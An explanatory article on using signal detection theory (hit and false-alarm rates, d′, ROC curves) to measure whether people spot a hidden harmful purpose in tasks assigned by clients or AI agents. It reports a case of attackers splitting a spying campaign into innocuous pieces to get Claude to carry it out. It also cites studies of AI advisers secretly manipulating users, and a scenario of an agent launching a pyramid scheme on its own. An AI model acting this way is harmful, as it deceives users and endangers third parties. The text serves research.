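# Measuring How Well People Detect a Hidden Harmful Purpose in the Tasks They Are Given

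## What does it mean to detect a hidden purpose in a task?

People often do work for others without knowing what it is for. A courier rarely knows what a parcel contains, and a temp who types up a list of addresses may never learn who wanted it. This ignorance is almost always harmless, but occasionally the work serves a harmful plan that the person who assigned it hasn't disclosed. Detecting the hidden purpose means distinguishing such a task from an ordinary one, using only what the worker can see.

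The standard method in psychology for measuring such judgements is signal detection theory, which treats them as yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence and counts correct suspicions separately from mistaken ones. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and it later spread to psychology and diagnosis. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, list several questions of this form, including whether a suitcase holds explosives, a speaker is lying or a tax return deserves an audit. Whether a task serves a harmful plan is also a question of this form. Most of the evidence on how well people answer it comes from related research on paid online piecework (crowd work), phishing emails and lying.

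### One job, two possible plans

Suppose a woman takes a small job through an online marketplace to photograph the entrance of an office building at eight, noon and six every weekday for a week. A delivery firm could want those pictures to find out when a van can stop outside, and a burglar could want them to find out when the entrance is quiet. The wording, the pay and the pictures might be identical in both cases.

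The *director* is the person or AI system that assigns the task, and the *task-doer* is the person who carries it out. A *subtask* is the one piece of a larger plan that the task-doer sees, such as the week of photographs. A *concealed purpose* is a harmful goal that the subtask serves and that nobody tells the task-doer about. If the plan is a burglary, the burglary is the concealed purpose. A delivery firm might also request the photographs without explaining why, as most clients would, but its job has no concealed purpose in this sense because its goal is harmless.

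Strangeness alone does not show that a task is harmful. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), a report for the newspaper El País, describes two odd jobs on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) to hire people. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them to do so. The job was harmless, and the client turned out to be an artist trying out the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the City Hall for ten minutes and filming it. That job may well have been harmless too, but the client gave no reason for it, so an outsider can't tell.

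### Four outcomes and three rates

A task may or may not serve a harmful plan, and the person doing it may or may not suspect that it does. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, names the four combinations using the example of a radiologist who searches a scan for a tumour. The same four names apply to the photographer.

| | The pictures are for a burglar | The pictures are for a delivery firm |
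|---|---|---|
| **She suspects a harmful purpose** | Hit: she thinks someone is planning a crime, and someone is | False alarm: she thinks someone is planning a crime, but the firm is planning its van stops |
| **She suspects nothing** | Miss: she helps the burglar without a second thought | Correct rejection: she takes the job for ordinary work, and it is |

Medical writers call these outcomes true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative.

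The photographer cannot tell a miss from a correct rejection, because in both cases she takes the pictures, collects the money and goes home. She learns of a miss only if the burglary makes the news and she connects it with her work, whereas a radiologist can check a diagnosis against a biopsy. This is one reason why researchers cannot count the four outcomes by asking people about their past jobs. To count them, someone has to know the true purpose of each task.

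Even a sharper photographer could not avoid every error. Swets and colleagues trace diagnostic errors to overlapping evidence. High eye pressure usually accompanies glaucoma, but some healthy eyes have it and some diseased eyes do not. Similarly, a harmless client may write a listing that sounds secretive, and a burglar may write one that sounds ordinary.

Outcome counts become useful when converted to rates. The *hit rate* is the share of harmful tasks that draw suspicion, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless tasks that do. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* gives the example of a hypothetical memory test with 50 items the participant has seen before and 50 new ones. The participant calls 40 of the old items "old", a hit rate of 40/50, or 0.80, and also calls 5 of the new items "old", a false-alarm rate of 5/50, or 0.10. The miss rate (0.20) is one minus the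 hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate (0.90) is one minus the false-alarm rate, so neither adds information. The arithmetic is the same when burglars' jobs replace the old items and delivery firms' jobs replace the new ones.

The hit rate is the share of harmful tasks that raise suspicion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless tasks that do. The false-alarm rate is easily confused with the share of suspicions that turn out to be wrong. In the memory test, that share is 5 out of 45, which is close to the false-alarm rate of 0.10 only because the test has as many old items as new ones.

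That mix is the third quantity, the *base rate*, which is the share of all assigned tasks that serve a harmful purpose. An experimenter chooses the base rate, and the equivalent figure in the memory test is one half. On a working marketplace nobody sets it or can work it out from the listings, because they leave out concealed purposes.

### Why the question has become practical

Directors have always been able to hire strangers for errands, but RentAHuman opened in February 2026 with the idea that software could do the hiring. By its own count, it now has more than 787,000 profiles, which list over 100 countries. A client describes the task, the place and the proof required. People apply, and the client chooses among them or lets an AI agent choose. The worker does the job and sends in the proof, and the client's approval releases the payment from escrow. An agent can also act as the client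 through an API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside services. The home page gives inspecting a storefront as a sample task, so a request for a week of entrance photographs would hardly seem unusual.

Having a profile on the site does not mean that someone is working through it. The business is still small, and Pérez Colomé reports that its success remains symbolic. However, the site is open to inspection, and two groups of researchers have gone through its listings.

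Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings on 20 February, when the earliest was about two weeks old. They observed that workers see only a task's description, not its objective. For example, a request to telephone a public institution and confirm its opening hours looks benign whatever its purpose. The researchers could trace the channel each listing came through, which was the website for 204, the API for 52 and MCP for 47. Workers could not trace the channel, and the platform labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that had used the API or MCP. The channel is imperfect evidence of whether a poster is human, because a person can hold an API key and a program can operate a web browser, but the label was even less informative.

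Labelling has changed somewhat since. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from 31 May, nearly all of them from RentAHuman, and found 676 labelled as human, 72 as agent or bot and 31 as "other". Users or the platform supply these labels, and there is no way to verify them from the public data. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents, which makes the distinction between human and agent posters even less clear. Even with an accurate label, the photographer would know whether a human or an agent hired her but not why, and a human poster could be planning a burglary.

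She does have the wording of the job, its price, its category, a display name and whatever the client writes back if she asks. Little of this necessarily stands out. In YeckehZaare's sample, 48.5% of listings called for some action in the physical world and 37.1% included a request for a photograph as proof, so such a request is ordinary there.

Outsiders who read the listings at leisure face the same difficulty. In February an agent advertised for someone to meet a man named David at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar coded the listing independently, and both marked it as relevant to security. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper, reprints it as an example of the site's experimental and meme-worthy material. Without knowing what the errand was for, nobody can say whether a worker who found it suspicious would have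 scored a hit or a false alarm.

The underlying concern is plans that someone has deliberately split up. Krook imagines an AI agent that divides a criminal plan into errands and hires a different person for each one. Every errand is legal and looks innocuous, and no worker sees enough to recognise the plan.

In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer who signed up to the site as a worker describes something closer to the photographer's job. The goal is to learn a particular person's daily movements, and one of the hired workers only confirms what time someone leaves a building in the morning. Workers can also serve a hidden harmful purpose that no human chose. In another of Krook's scenarios, a user asks an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent decides on its own to set up a pyramid scheme and hires people to run the physical side of it.

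These thought experiments show that such a division of labour is conceivable, but not that it is common. In a documented case, the technique was used on an AI model instead of a human worker. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* recounts how a Chinese state-sponsored group got Anthropic's AI model Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests and feeding the model the attack in innocuous pieces. The case offers no evidence on whether people would have noticed more than the model did, which remains an open question.

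### What counts as detecting it

Suppose a researcher gives the burglar's version of the photography job to a hundred people. Forty privately wonder whether something is wrong, and twelve of those forty say so to the client or the platform. Nine people turn the job down, and three name burglary as the likely aim. The researcher could report any of these as the number who "detected" the purpose, so the hit rate could be 0.40, 0.12, 0.09 or 0.03.

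The forty have *private suspicion*, which is what a person believes about the task. The twelve have gone on to *voiced suspicion*, which is what a person reports or acts on. People can easily suspect something without voicing it. Krook expects that some hired workers would suspect a crime and take a "don't ask questions" approach, which the law may hold against them. A study that counted only complaints would score these workers as having noticed nothing.

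*Refusal* is simpler to observe but harder to interpret. The photographer might decline because she thinks a burglar is behind the job, or because it is raining or the client wants to see her passport. YeckehZaare found requests for workers' proof of identity in 30.9% of the listings examined. A refusal is evidence of suspicion only if suspicion caused it. Many people will also finish a job that makes them uneasy, particularly when they need the money.

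Swets and colleagues point out that a diagnostic question can concern whether a condition is present or whether to take some action, and that a decision-maker with several possible actions can set a separate threshold for each. A photographer who puts the chance of a burglary at one in twenty might feel uneasy and carry on. At one in five she might ask the client what the pictures are for, and at one in two she might walk away. Her estimate could be equally well founded in all three cases. Each measure therefore needs its own false-alarm rate, based on how many people given the delivery firm's version wondered, complained or declined.

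A *correct guess at the goal* is different again, because it concerns what the plan is. The photographer may be sure that something is wrong but have no idea what. She may also guess the goal and see no harm in it. For example, a worker might correctly work out that a client wants to know when his wife leaves her office, but assume this is ordinary family business. A guess can also get the details wrong even though the suspicion behind it is right. Someone who thinks the burglar is a jealous husband has named the wrong offence but has still recognised a harmful task. Researchers have to decide before scoring the answers whether to count such a guess as correct.

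## Why is the share of people who "noticed something" not enough?

Of the hundred people who took the burglar's photography job, forty wondered whether something was wrong. That hit rate of 0.40 doesn't show whether they detected the harmful purpose, so the researcher needs another hundred people who take the same job from the delivery firm. If only five of them wonder too, something about the burglar's version made people more suspicious. If forty do, people couldn't tell the two jobs apart, and their suspicion came from their own wariness or from the oddity of the work.

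Someone who suspects every client has a hit rate of 100%, even if she never reads a listing. A study can likewise raise its noticing rate by recruiting wary people or opening with a warning about crime, even if nobody gets better at telling harmful jobs from harmless ones. A low rate is just as hard to interpret. If only ten people in a hundred suspect the harmful version but nobody suspects the harmless one, those ten were probably responding to something real.

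Two experiments from other fields show how much false alarms, where people report noticing something that wasn't there, can matter. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, gave people a demanding visual task, added an extra object to the display for some of them, and then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one version, 71% of those shown the extra object said yes, against 7.2% of those not shown it. Most of the yes answers in the first group therefore came from seeing something on the screen.

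In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) had 905 people work in teams of three over a ten-minute text chat, without telling them that some teammates were AI systems. Afterwards the participants labelled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure". They labelled 30.8% of the AI teammates "AI", but also 27.6% of the human teammates, so almost all of their apparent detection could have come from a general readiness to say "AI". Although the participants were judging a concealed identity rather than a concealed purpose, measuring detection of a hidden purpose requires the same comparison, between how often people report one when it is there and how often they report one when it isn't.

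People who answer "no" may also have noticed something. In another of Nartker and colleagues' experiments, 28.6% of people said they hadn't noticed a red line that flashed up beside the main display. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of them chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They would get that score if about a quarter of them knew the side and the rest guessed. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may say no because they doubt that what they saw counts as unusual, or because they don't want to seem distracted from their task. A worker answering a client's questionnaire could say no for similar reasons.

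### Hiring one crowd to act against another

The closest experiment with real hired workers is more than a decade old. In *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014) tested whether an attacker could recruit people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to steal information from someone else's task there or corrupt its results. They used 1,140 different workers, with at least 140 in each condition.

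The researchers posted two tasks under different client names so that they appeared unrelated. The first, which they call the attack task, linked workers to the second, the target task, where they had to type out the text in a picture. Each task paid five cents. In the baseline condition, workers only had to do the target task, come back and click a "done" button, and 73.8% completed it.

In the extraction study, workers also had to bring back what they had read. One group saw a computer-generated credit card that was obviously fake, with a number starting 01234 and the name "Card Holder". Another saw a photograph of a card that looked real, though it was also fake. The completion rate was 62.1% for the first card and 32.8% for the second. The completion rates are easier to compare with noticing rates when turned round:

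| What the attack task required | Completed | Did not complete |
|---|---|---|
| Do the target task and click "done" | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| Bring back the text of an obviously fake credit card | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| Bring back the text of a real-looking credit card | 32.8% | 67.2% |

Many people evidently abandon five-cent jobs for reasons unrelated to crime. When there was nothing to hand over, 26% of workers did not finish. When the task asked for the details of a credit card that nobody could have used, 38% did not hand them over, and for a real-looking card the figure was 67%. Reporting only the 67% would be truthful, but readers would probably take it as strong detection.

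The gap between the two cards is still large. With the harmless fake card, 62 in every hundred people completed the job, and 33 did with the real-looking one. If the fake card shows how many people would have dropped out anyway, the real-looking card put off another 29 in every hundred, or about 47% of those who would otherwise have finished. Measured against the baseline instead, the figure is about 56%. Lasecki and colleagues conclude that some workers can recognise an attack and object to it, which is a reasonable reading of the drop.

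The choice of comparison matters because neither the baseline nor the fake card is a perfect match. The baseline involves less work, since nobody has to copy anything back. The fake card involves the same kind of copying, but it is still a credit card, and some workers may have been put off by that. The difference between the fake card and the baseline was not statistically significant. But when the picture showed handwriting instead of a card, 78% completed the job, significantly more than the 62.1% for the fake card. Suspicion could explain that difference, but so could the tedium of typing a name, a number and an expiry date instead of a word. The two cards also differed in more than apparent harm, because one was a photograph and the other a clean computer image, which may have been easier to read.

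The experiment gives good reason to doubt that workers who didn't finish a task suspected harm. Counting each unfinished task as an alarm gives a hit rate of 0.67 and a false-alarm rate of 0.38. These rates can be used to calculate d′, a measure of sensitivity (how well a person's evidence separates harmful tasks from harmless ones), but the result would describe workers' ability to detect harm only if not finishing meant that they suspected it.

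### Noticing without quitting, and quitting without noticing

The best evidence comes from the same paper's second study, in which the attack task told workers what answer to type into the target task. In one condition, the picture showed the clearly handwritten word "length", and workers were told to type "sun". Significantly fewer workers completed this job than in the baseline. Of those who did the transcription, only 28% typed "sun". The rest typed "length", which suggests that they saw the instruction was wrong and quietly ignored it. Counting only the people who left the job would miss these workers.

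In the other condition, the picture showed a scrawled "fun" that could also pass for "gun" or "sun", and the instruction was again to type "sun". 75.0% completed the job, almost the same as the baseline's 73.8%. The instruction also worked, changing the most common answer from "gun" to "sun".

Lasecki and colleagues call this the innocent condition because the suggested answer looks plausible to the worker. It is also the part of their experiment closest to a concealed purpose, since one client was using workers to plant a wrong answer in another client's results, and the workers had no easy way to tell that it was wrong. They were no less likely to complete the task than workers who had nothing to be alarmed about. The harm was tiny, and some workers may have wondered why a stranger was dictating their answer, but the researchers didn't ask them.

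In the credit card condition, by contrast, the harm was visible. A worker looked at what seemed to be someone's card and had to decide whether to pass its number to a third party. Nothing in the photographer's pictures shows a burglary, so someone who would never copy a stranger's card number might take the pictures without hesitation. The 67% is therefore not even a rough estimate of how many people would detect the hidden purpose of her job.

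The third of workers who did return the details of the real-looking card may not have missed anything either. Some may have recognised the card but wanted the five cents, and others may have assumed it was a test. Lasecki and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show why the content of the target task changed people's willingness to do it, and they leave isolating workers' reasons to future research. They examined one possible influence, pay, in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015). They also mention that workers contacted them about the attack task, which is the clearest form of voiced suspicion, but they do not say how many.

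The extraction rate is the percentage of workers who came back with the answer, out of those who finished the target task. It therefore excludes anyone who saw the card and closed the window before finishing the transcription. If the real-looking card made more people do that than the fake one, the published rates understate its effect.

### Experiments with a hidden aim

More recent experiments do hide the harmful aim, but from people who get advice from an AI system rather than people who work for one. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice while it secretly tried to push them towards a harmful belief. About half used an interface that flagged the chatbot's manipulative tactics and explained its possible hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared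 with 15.3 points for the rest, and they rated its advice as more biased.

Every participant had a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment has no false-alarm rate. The warnings may have helped people recognise manipulation, or they may have made people distrust whatever the chatbot wrote. The same warnings might have lowered an honest chatbot's ratings just as much. Smith and colleagues caution that badly calibrated warnings can make people distrust everything, but the experiment needed a group with an honest chatbot to show whether theirs did. They also argue that awareness alone should not define success, since a person may recognise manipulation and still follow the advice.

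*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included the missing control group, whose AI adviser was neutral. A second group's adviser had a hidden goal of steering them to a particular harmful option, and a third group's adviser had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The 233 participants worked through hypothetical decisions, either about purchases such as a fitness tracker or about emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again.

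Afterwards, the participants described their impressions in their own words, and nobody asked them about ulterior motives. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of those with the manipulative adviser mentioned such motives, as did 28.9% of those whose adviser also had the list of tactics and none of those with the neutral adviser. The 13.2% would be impossible to interpret without the neutral group for comparison. Since nobody in that group mentioned ulterior motives, the remarks look like responses to the advisers' behaviour, although most people who had a manipulative adviser didn't mention such motives.

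The result was less clear in the emotional scenarios, where 2.5% of participants mentioned ulterior motives with the neutral adviser, compared with 8.1% and 9.7% with the two manipulative ones. These differences were not statistically significant. The 233 participants were split into six groups of about 39, so one person's remark changes a group's rate by two or three percentage points. The zero rate is also uncertain, because a group of that size could easily produce no false alarms even if the true rate were 5%.

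Sabour and colleagues come closest to measuring unprompted suspicion of a hidden aim compared with a harmless control. However, their participants were the targets of the plan and had a long conversation in which the adviser could reveal its aim. The photographer is being used in a plan against somebody else, and she may have only a few lines of text to go on.

People can also notice something odd without suspecting a harmful purpose. *SusBench* (2025) planted dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, on shopping and other websites. Interviewers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and why there were so many pop-ups and protection plans. Some attributed these to the way companies normally advertise and collect customer data. The photographer might likewise notice that her client wants pictures at exactly the same times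 each day and conclude that delivery firms are thorough. A survey that asked only whether she had noticed anything unusual could count her as a success.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that records the suspicions of both people who carry out parts of a harmful plan without being told about it and people who carry out matched harmless tasks. We therefore lack direct evidence on how well people infer a concealed plan from a subtask.

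Harris (2011), in *Dirty Deeds Done Dirt Cheap*, pointed out that crowdsourcing can serve unethical objectives, with or without the participants' knowledge. Research has since concentrated on cases where they do know. Harris and Srinivasan, in *Crowdsourcing and Ethics*, surveyed crowd workers' reluctance to do unethical tasks and then tested what might encourage them to knowingly violate privacy norms. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes two studies in which people were less willing than language models to carry out fully unethical instructions. This research concerns how people respond to wrongdoing they can see, but someone who refuses to take part in such wrongdoing can still miss a hidden plan.

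Studies of the marketplaces where AI agents hire people have the opposite limitation, because they cover the tasks but not the workers' beliefs. Krook calls the area under-researched. YeckehZaare examined what listings request, not what workers experience. Mehta and Deshkumar reported errors of both kinds for a set of seven screening rules, which flagged 52 of their 303 listings with one false positive. But those rules are based on warning signs in the text, and the researchers checked them against their own reading of the same text, so a harmful job with an innocent description would count as harmless. They experienced the worker's side directly only once, when one of them applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid.

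## How do d′, the criterion and the ROC curve separate skill from suspiciousness?

A study with matched harmless tasks produces two rates, and researchers have to decide how to combine them. Suppose in each of two groups of workers, half get the burglar's photography job and half get the delivery firm's. In Group A, 60% of those given the burglar's job suspect it, and 40% of those given the delivery firm's job suspect it. In Group B, the figures are 30% and 10%.

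Group A is twice as good as Group B by hit rate alone. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate makes the groups equal, at 20 percentage points each. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate favours Group B, with a ratio of 3 against Group A's 1.5. Wixted (2026) points out in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* that every such measure implies a theory of how people reach their judgements, even when researchers choose it to avoid theory. The assumptions of signal detection theory are at least explicit, so researchers can check them.

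### Two bell curves and a criterion

The theory assumes that each task arouses some amount of suspicion in the person who reads it. Kaivanto (2014), in *The effect of decentralized behavioral decision making on system-level risk*, models phishing this way, with a score for each email that tends to be higher if the email is malicious. A chatty listing from a delivery firm might arouse very little suspicion in the photographer, while a curt one might arouse somewhat more. The same listing could also worry her more on one day than on another, depending on her mood and attention.

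The model assumes that the suspicion aroused by harmless tasks follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, with most tasks near the average. Nobody can observe suspicion directly, so its scale is arbitrary. By convention, the average for harmless tasks is zero and the unit is their standard deviation, which measures the curve's width. About 68% of harmless tasks fall within one standard deviation of the average.

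Harmful tasks follow a second bell curve, which the simplest version of the model assumes is equally wide. If anything in the harmful listings hints at their purpose, their curve is higher on the scale, and d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the two centres. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the burglar's listings look no more suspicious than anyone else's. When d′ is 2, the curves still overlap, but the average harmful task arouses more suspicion than about 98% of harmless ones.

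A person raises an alarm when her suspicion exceeds her criterion. Her hit rate is therefore the share of the harmful curve that lies above the criterion, and her false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve above the same point. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) illustrates this with a d′ of 2 and a criterion half a standard deviation above the harmless average, which gives a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. Raising the criterion to 1 standard deviation, halfway between the two averages, lowers the rates to 84% and 16%. At 2 standard deviations, they are 50% and 2%. She raises fewer alarms at each step, but she is just as good at telling the tasks apart, because her d′ is still 2.

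The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the person suspects nothing, to the top right, where she suspects everything. If she can't tell harmful tasks from harmless ones, the curve is a straight diagonal, because both rates rise equally. The better she can tell them apart, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner, where she would catch every harmful task with no false alarms. A warning about crime that only makes people warier moves them along the same curve, while training that helps them recognise harmful listings moves them to a higher one.

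### Calculating d′ and c

The calculation needs two functions that convert between positions on a bell curve and proportions. Φ (the Greek letter phi) takes a position, in standard deviations from the centre, and gives the share of the area under the curve to its left. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(1.28) is 0.90. The function z does the reverse, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. In Excel, z is NORM.S.INV.

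Suppose the criterion lies at position k. The harmless curve is symmetrical around zero, so the share above k equals the share below −k. This means that F = Φ(−k), or z(F) = −k. The harmful curve has the same shape but sits d′ further up, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other makes k disappear:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Because the criterion cancels out, d′ can measure skill separately from suspiciousness. The usual measure of the criterion is c, its distance from the midpoint between the two curves:

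c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A positive c means the person needs a lot of evidence before raising an alarm, and a negative c means she raises one readily. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, so readers need to check the formula before comparing values from different studies.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, follows from d′ as well. Imagine picking one harmful and one harmless task at random and comparing how much suspicion they arouse. The difference is d′ on average, and because both tasks vary, its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1. The chance that the harmful task arouses more suspicion is therefore:

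AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

For Group A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.51 and c is 0. For Group B, z(0.30) is −0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is 0.76 and c is 0.90.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| H − F | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.76 |
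| c | 0 | 0.90 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Group B notices the burglar half as often as Group A but is better at telling the burglar from the delivery firm. Its low hit rate comes from a strict criterion, nearly one standard deviation above the midpoint. If Group B relaxed its criterion until 40% of its members suspected the delivery firm, as in Group A, the model predicts that about 69% would suspect the burglar, compared with Group A's 60%. If Group A instead tightened its criterion until its false-alarm rate fell to Group B's 10%, its hit rate would drop to about 22%, below Group B's 30%.

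The same reasoning applies to the gap between private and voiced suspicion. Suppose that the burglar's job makes forty people in a hundred wonder and twelve complain, while the delivery firm's job makes twenty wonder and four complain. For private suspicion, d′ is 0.59 and c is 0.55. For complaints, d′ is 0.58 and c is 1.46. The complaints separate the two jobs almost as well as the private doubts do, although the 12% hit rate alone might suggest that people had little idea what was going on. The match will be this close only if complaining depends on how suspicious people are. If it depends mostly on how confident or busy they are, d′ will be lower for complaints.

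Confusing sensitivity with response bias can lead people to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different criteria. More medical knowledge would not have solved that part of the problem. Radiologists later learned to read every image with a lax criterion first, then recheck the positives with a strict one. Martin (2019), in *Phishing in Dark Waters*, measured both quantities when evaluating security training at the Texas Department of Transportation, and found that the informational part of the training affected sensitivity and response bias differently, which a single score would not have shown.

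### A d′ for the crowd workers

The formula can be applied to the credit card experiment by Lasecki and colleagues, in which one client hired workers to bring back text from another client's task. If not completing the job counts as an alarm, the hit rate for the real-looking card is 67.2%, and the false-alarm rate depends on which harmless job is used for comparison.

| Harmless comparison | Did not complete | d′ | AUC |
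|---|---|---|---|
| Bring back the text of an obviously fake card | 37.9% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Do the target task and click "done" | 26.2% | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| Bring back a handwritten word | 22% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

Workers who saw the real-looking card behaved the same way in all three rows, yet d′ is more than 60% higher in the last row than in the first. Anything that makes the harmful job less attractive than the harmless one, such as extra typing, adds to d′ as if it were skill at detecting harm. The fake card is the closest match, so 0.75 is the most defensible of the three values. With 140 workers per condition, the minimum in this experiment, its 95% margin of error is about ±0.3.

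People who quit for reasons unrelated to the card distort d′ in the opposite direction. They raise the quit rate in both jobs, which makes the jobs look harder to tell apart than they were. Suppose that the 26.2% who abandoned the simplest job were bored or distracted, and that the same share would have abandoned any five-cent job. Among the remaining workers, about 56% quit over the real-looking card and 16% over the fake one, which gives a d′ of 1.14 instead of 0.75. The true d′ could therefore be above or below 0.75.

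Another difficulty is that each worker did the job only once, so no individual has a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Nartker and colleagues had the same problem when they asked people whether they had noticed anything unusual, because nobody can be surprised by the same object twice. They pooled everyone's answers and analysed them as if they came from one person, a "super subject". The super subject's c was 0.45, which means that people as a group tended to say no unless they had fairly strong evidence.

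Pooling tends to lower the measured d′ when people's criteria differ. If everyone in a group has a d′ of 1 but their criteria vary with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.71. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend pooling only people with similar sensitivity and similar criteria. Crowd workers probably don't meet that condition, since some need the five cents much more than others. A pooled d′ can still show that a group responds differently to harmful and harmless tasks, but it probably understates how well a typical member can tell them apart.

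### When nobody raises a false alarm

The formula gives no finite value if either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because the tails of a bell curve never quite reach zero, so z(0) is minus infinity and z(1) is plus infinity. This easily happens in small studies. In the purchase scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, for example, nobody with the neutral AI adviser mentioned ulterior motives, so the rate was 0.

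A common solution is to replace each rate with (count + 0.5)/(n + 1), where the count is the number of hits or false alarms and n is the number of people or tasks. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this works reasonably well, and that its advocates apply it to every rate in a study, even when none is extreme. An older and more common method changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, but it produces biased estimates of sensitivity.

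The correction makes the calculation possible, but the result still depends heavily on very few people. Suppose the neutral group had 39 members and 5 of the 38 people with the manipulative adviser mentioned ulterior motives, which fits the published 13.2%. The corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/40, or 0.0125, and the corrected hit rate is 5.5/39, or 0.141, which gives a d′ of 1.17. If one person in the neutral group had also mentioned ulterior motives, d′ would have been 0.70. Wixted advises treating frequent extreme rates as a fault in the procedure, such as too few trials or too easy a task, and fixing the procedure first.

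### Four answers instead of two

One pair of hit and false-alarm rates gives a single point on the ROC curve, and the rest has to be inferred from the model's assumptions. Asking people to rate how suspicious they are gives several points from the same study. Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, had 97 students rate 160 emails as "definitely safe" (1), "possibly safe" (2), "possibly suspicious" (3) or "definitely suspicious" (4). The average ratings of safe and phishing emails overlapped, much as the two bell curves do. The average phishing email scored 2.79, but one safe email scored 3.26 and one phishing email only 1.46.

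Suppose that a hundred people rate the burglar's photography job on this scale and another hundred rate the delivery firm's.

| Answer | Burglar's version | Delivery firm's version |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely suspicious | 32 | 5 |
| Possibly suspicious | 23 | 15 |
| Possibly safe | 21 | 30 |
| Definitely safe | 24 | 50 |

A researcher can count only "definitely suspicious" as an alarm, or include "possibly suspicious", or include everything except "definitely safe". Each criterion is laxer than the one before and gives another point on the ROC curve, so four answer options produce three points.

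| What counts as an alarm | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Definitely suspicious" only | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| Either "suspicious" answer | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Anything except "definitely safe" | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Researchers often keep only the middle row. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, which used a 40-email version of the test, counted both "suspicious" answers as alarms and calculated d′ from the result. This is a reasonable summary if d′ is the same wherever the line falls, but in the example the same people's answers give a d′ from 0.71 to 1.18, depending on which answers the researcher counts as alarms.

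Stanislaw and Todorov construct a similar case with a six-point scale, in which d′ ranges from 0.84 to 1.86. They conclude that researchers should not use d′ unless they have evidence, preferably from ratings, that its assumptions hold.

### When one curve is wider than the other

Such a drift probably occurs because the two bell curves differ in width. In the photography example, reactions to the burglar's job vary more than reactions to the delivery firm's. Some people find the burglar's job definitely suspicious, and others see nothing wrong with it. A wide harmful curve extends far up the scale, so even a very strict criterion catches a fair number of harmful tasks. The equal-width formula then gives a higher d′, although skill has not changed.

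The ratings make it possible to estimate the difference. If both curves are bell-shaped, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line, and its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the harmful one. The three points in the example lie close to a line with a slope of 0.71, so the harmful curve is about 1.4 times as wide. The measure d_a takes this into account:

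d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Like d′, d_a is the distance between the two centres, but its unit is an average of the two widths (the square root of the mean of the squared standard deviations). If s is 1, d_a equals d′. For the three rows of the table, d_a is 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, so the drift has almost gone. The corresponding AUC is Φ(d_a/√2), or about 0.72.

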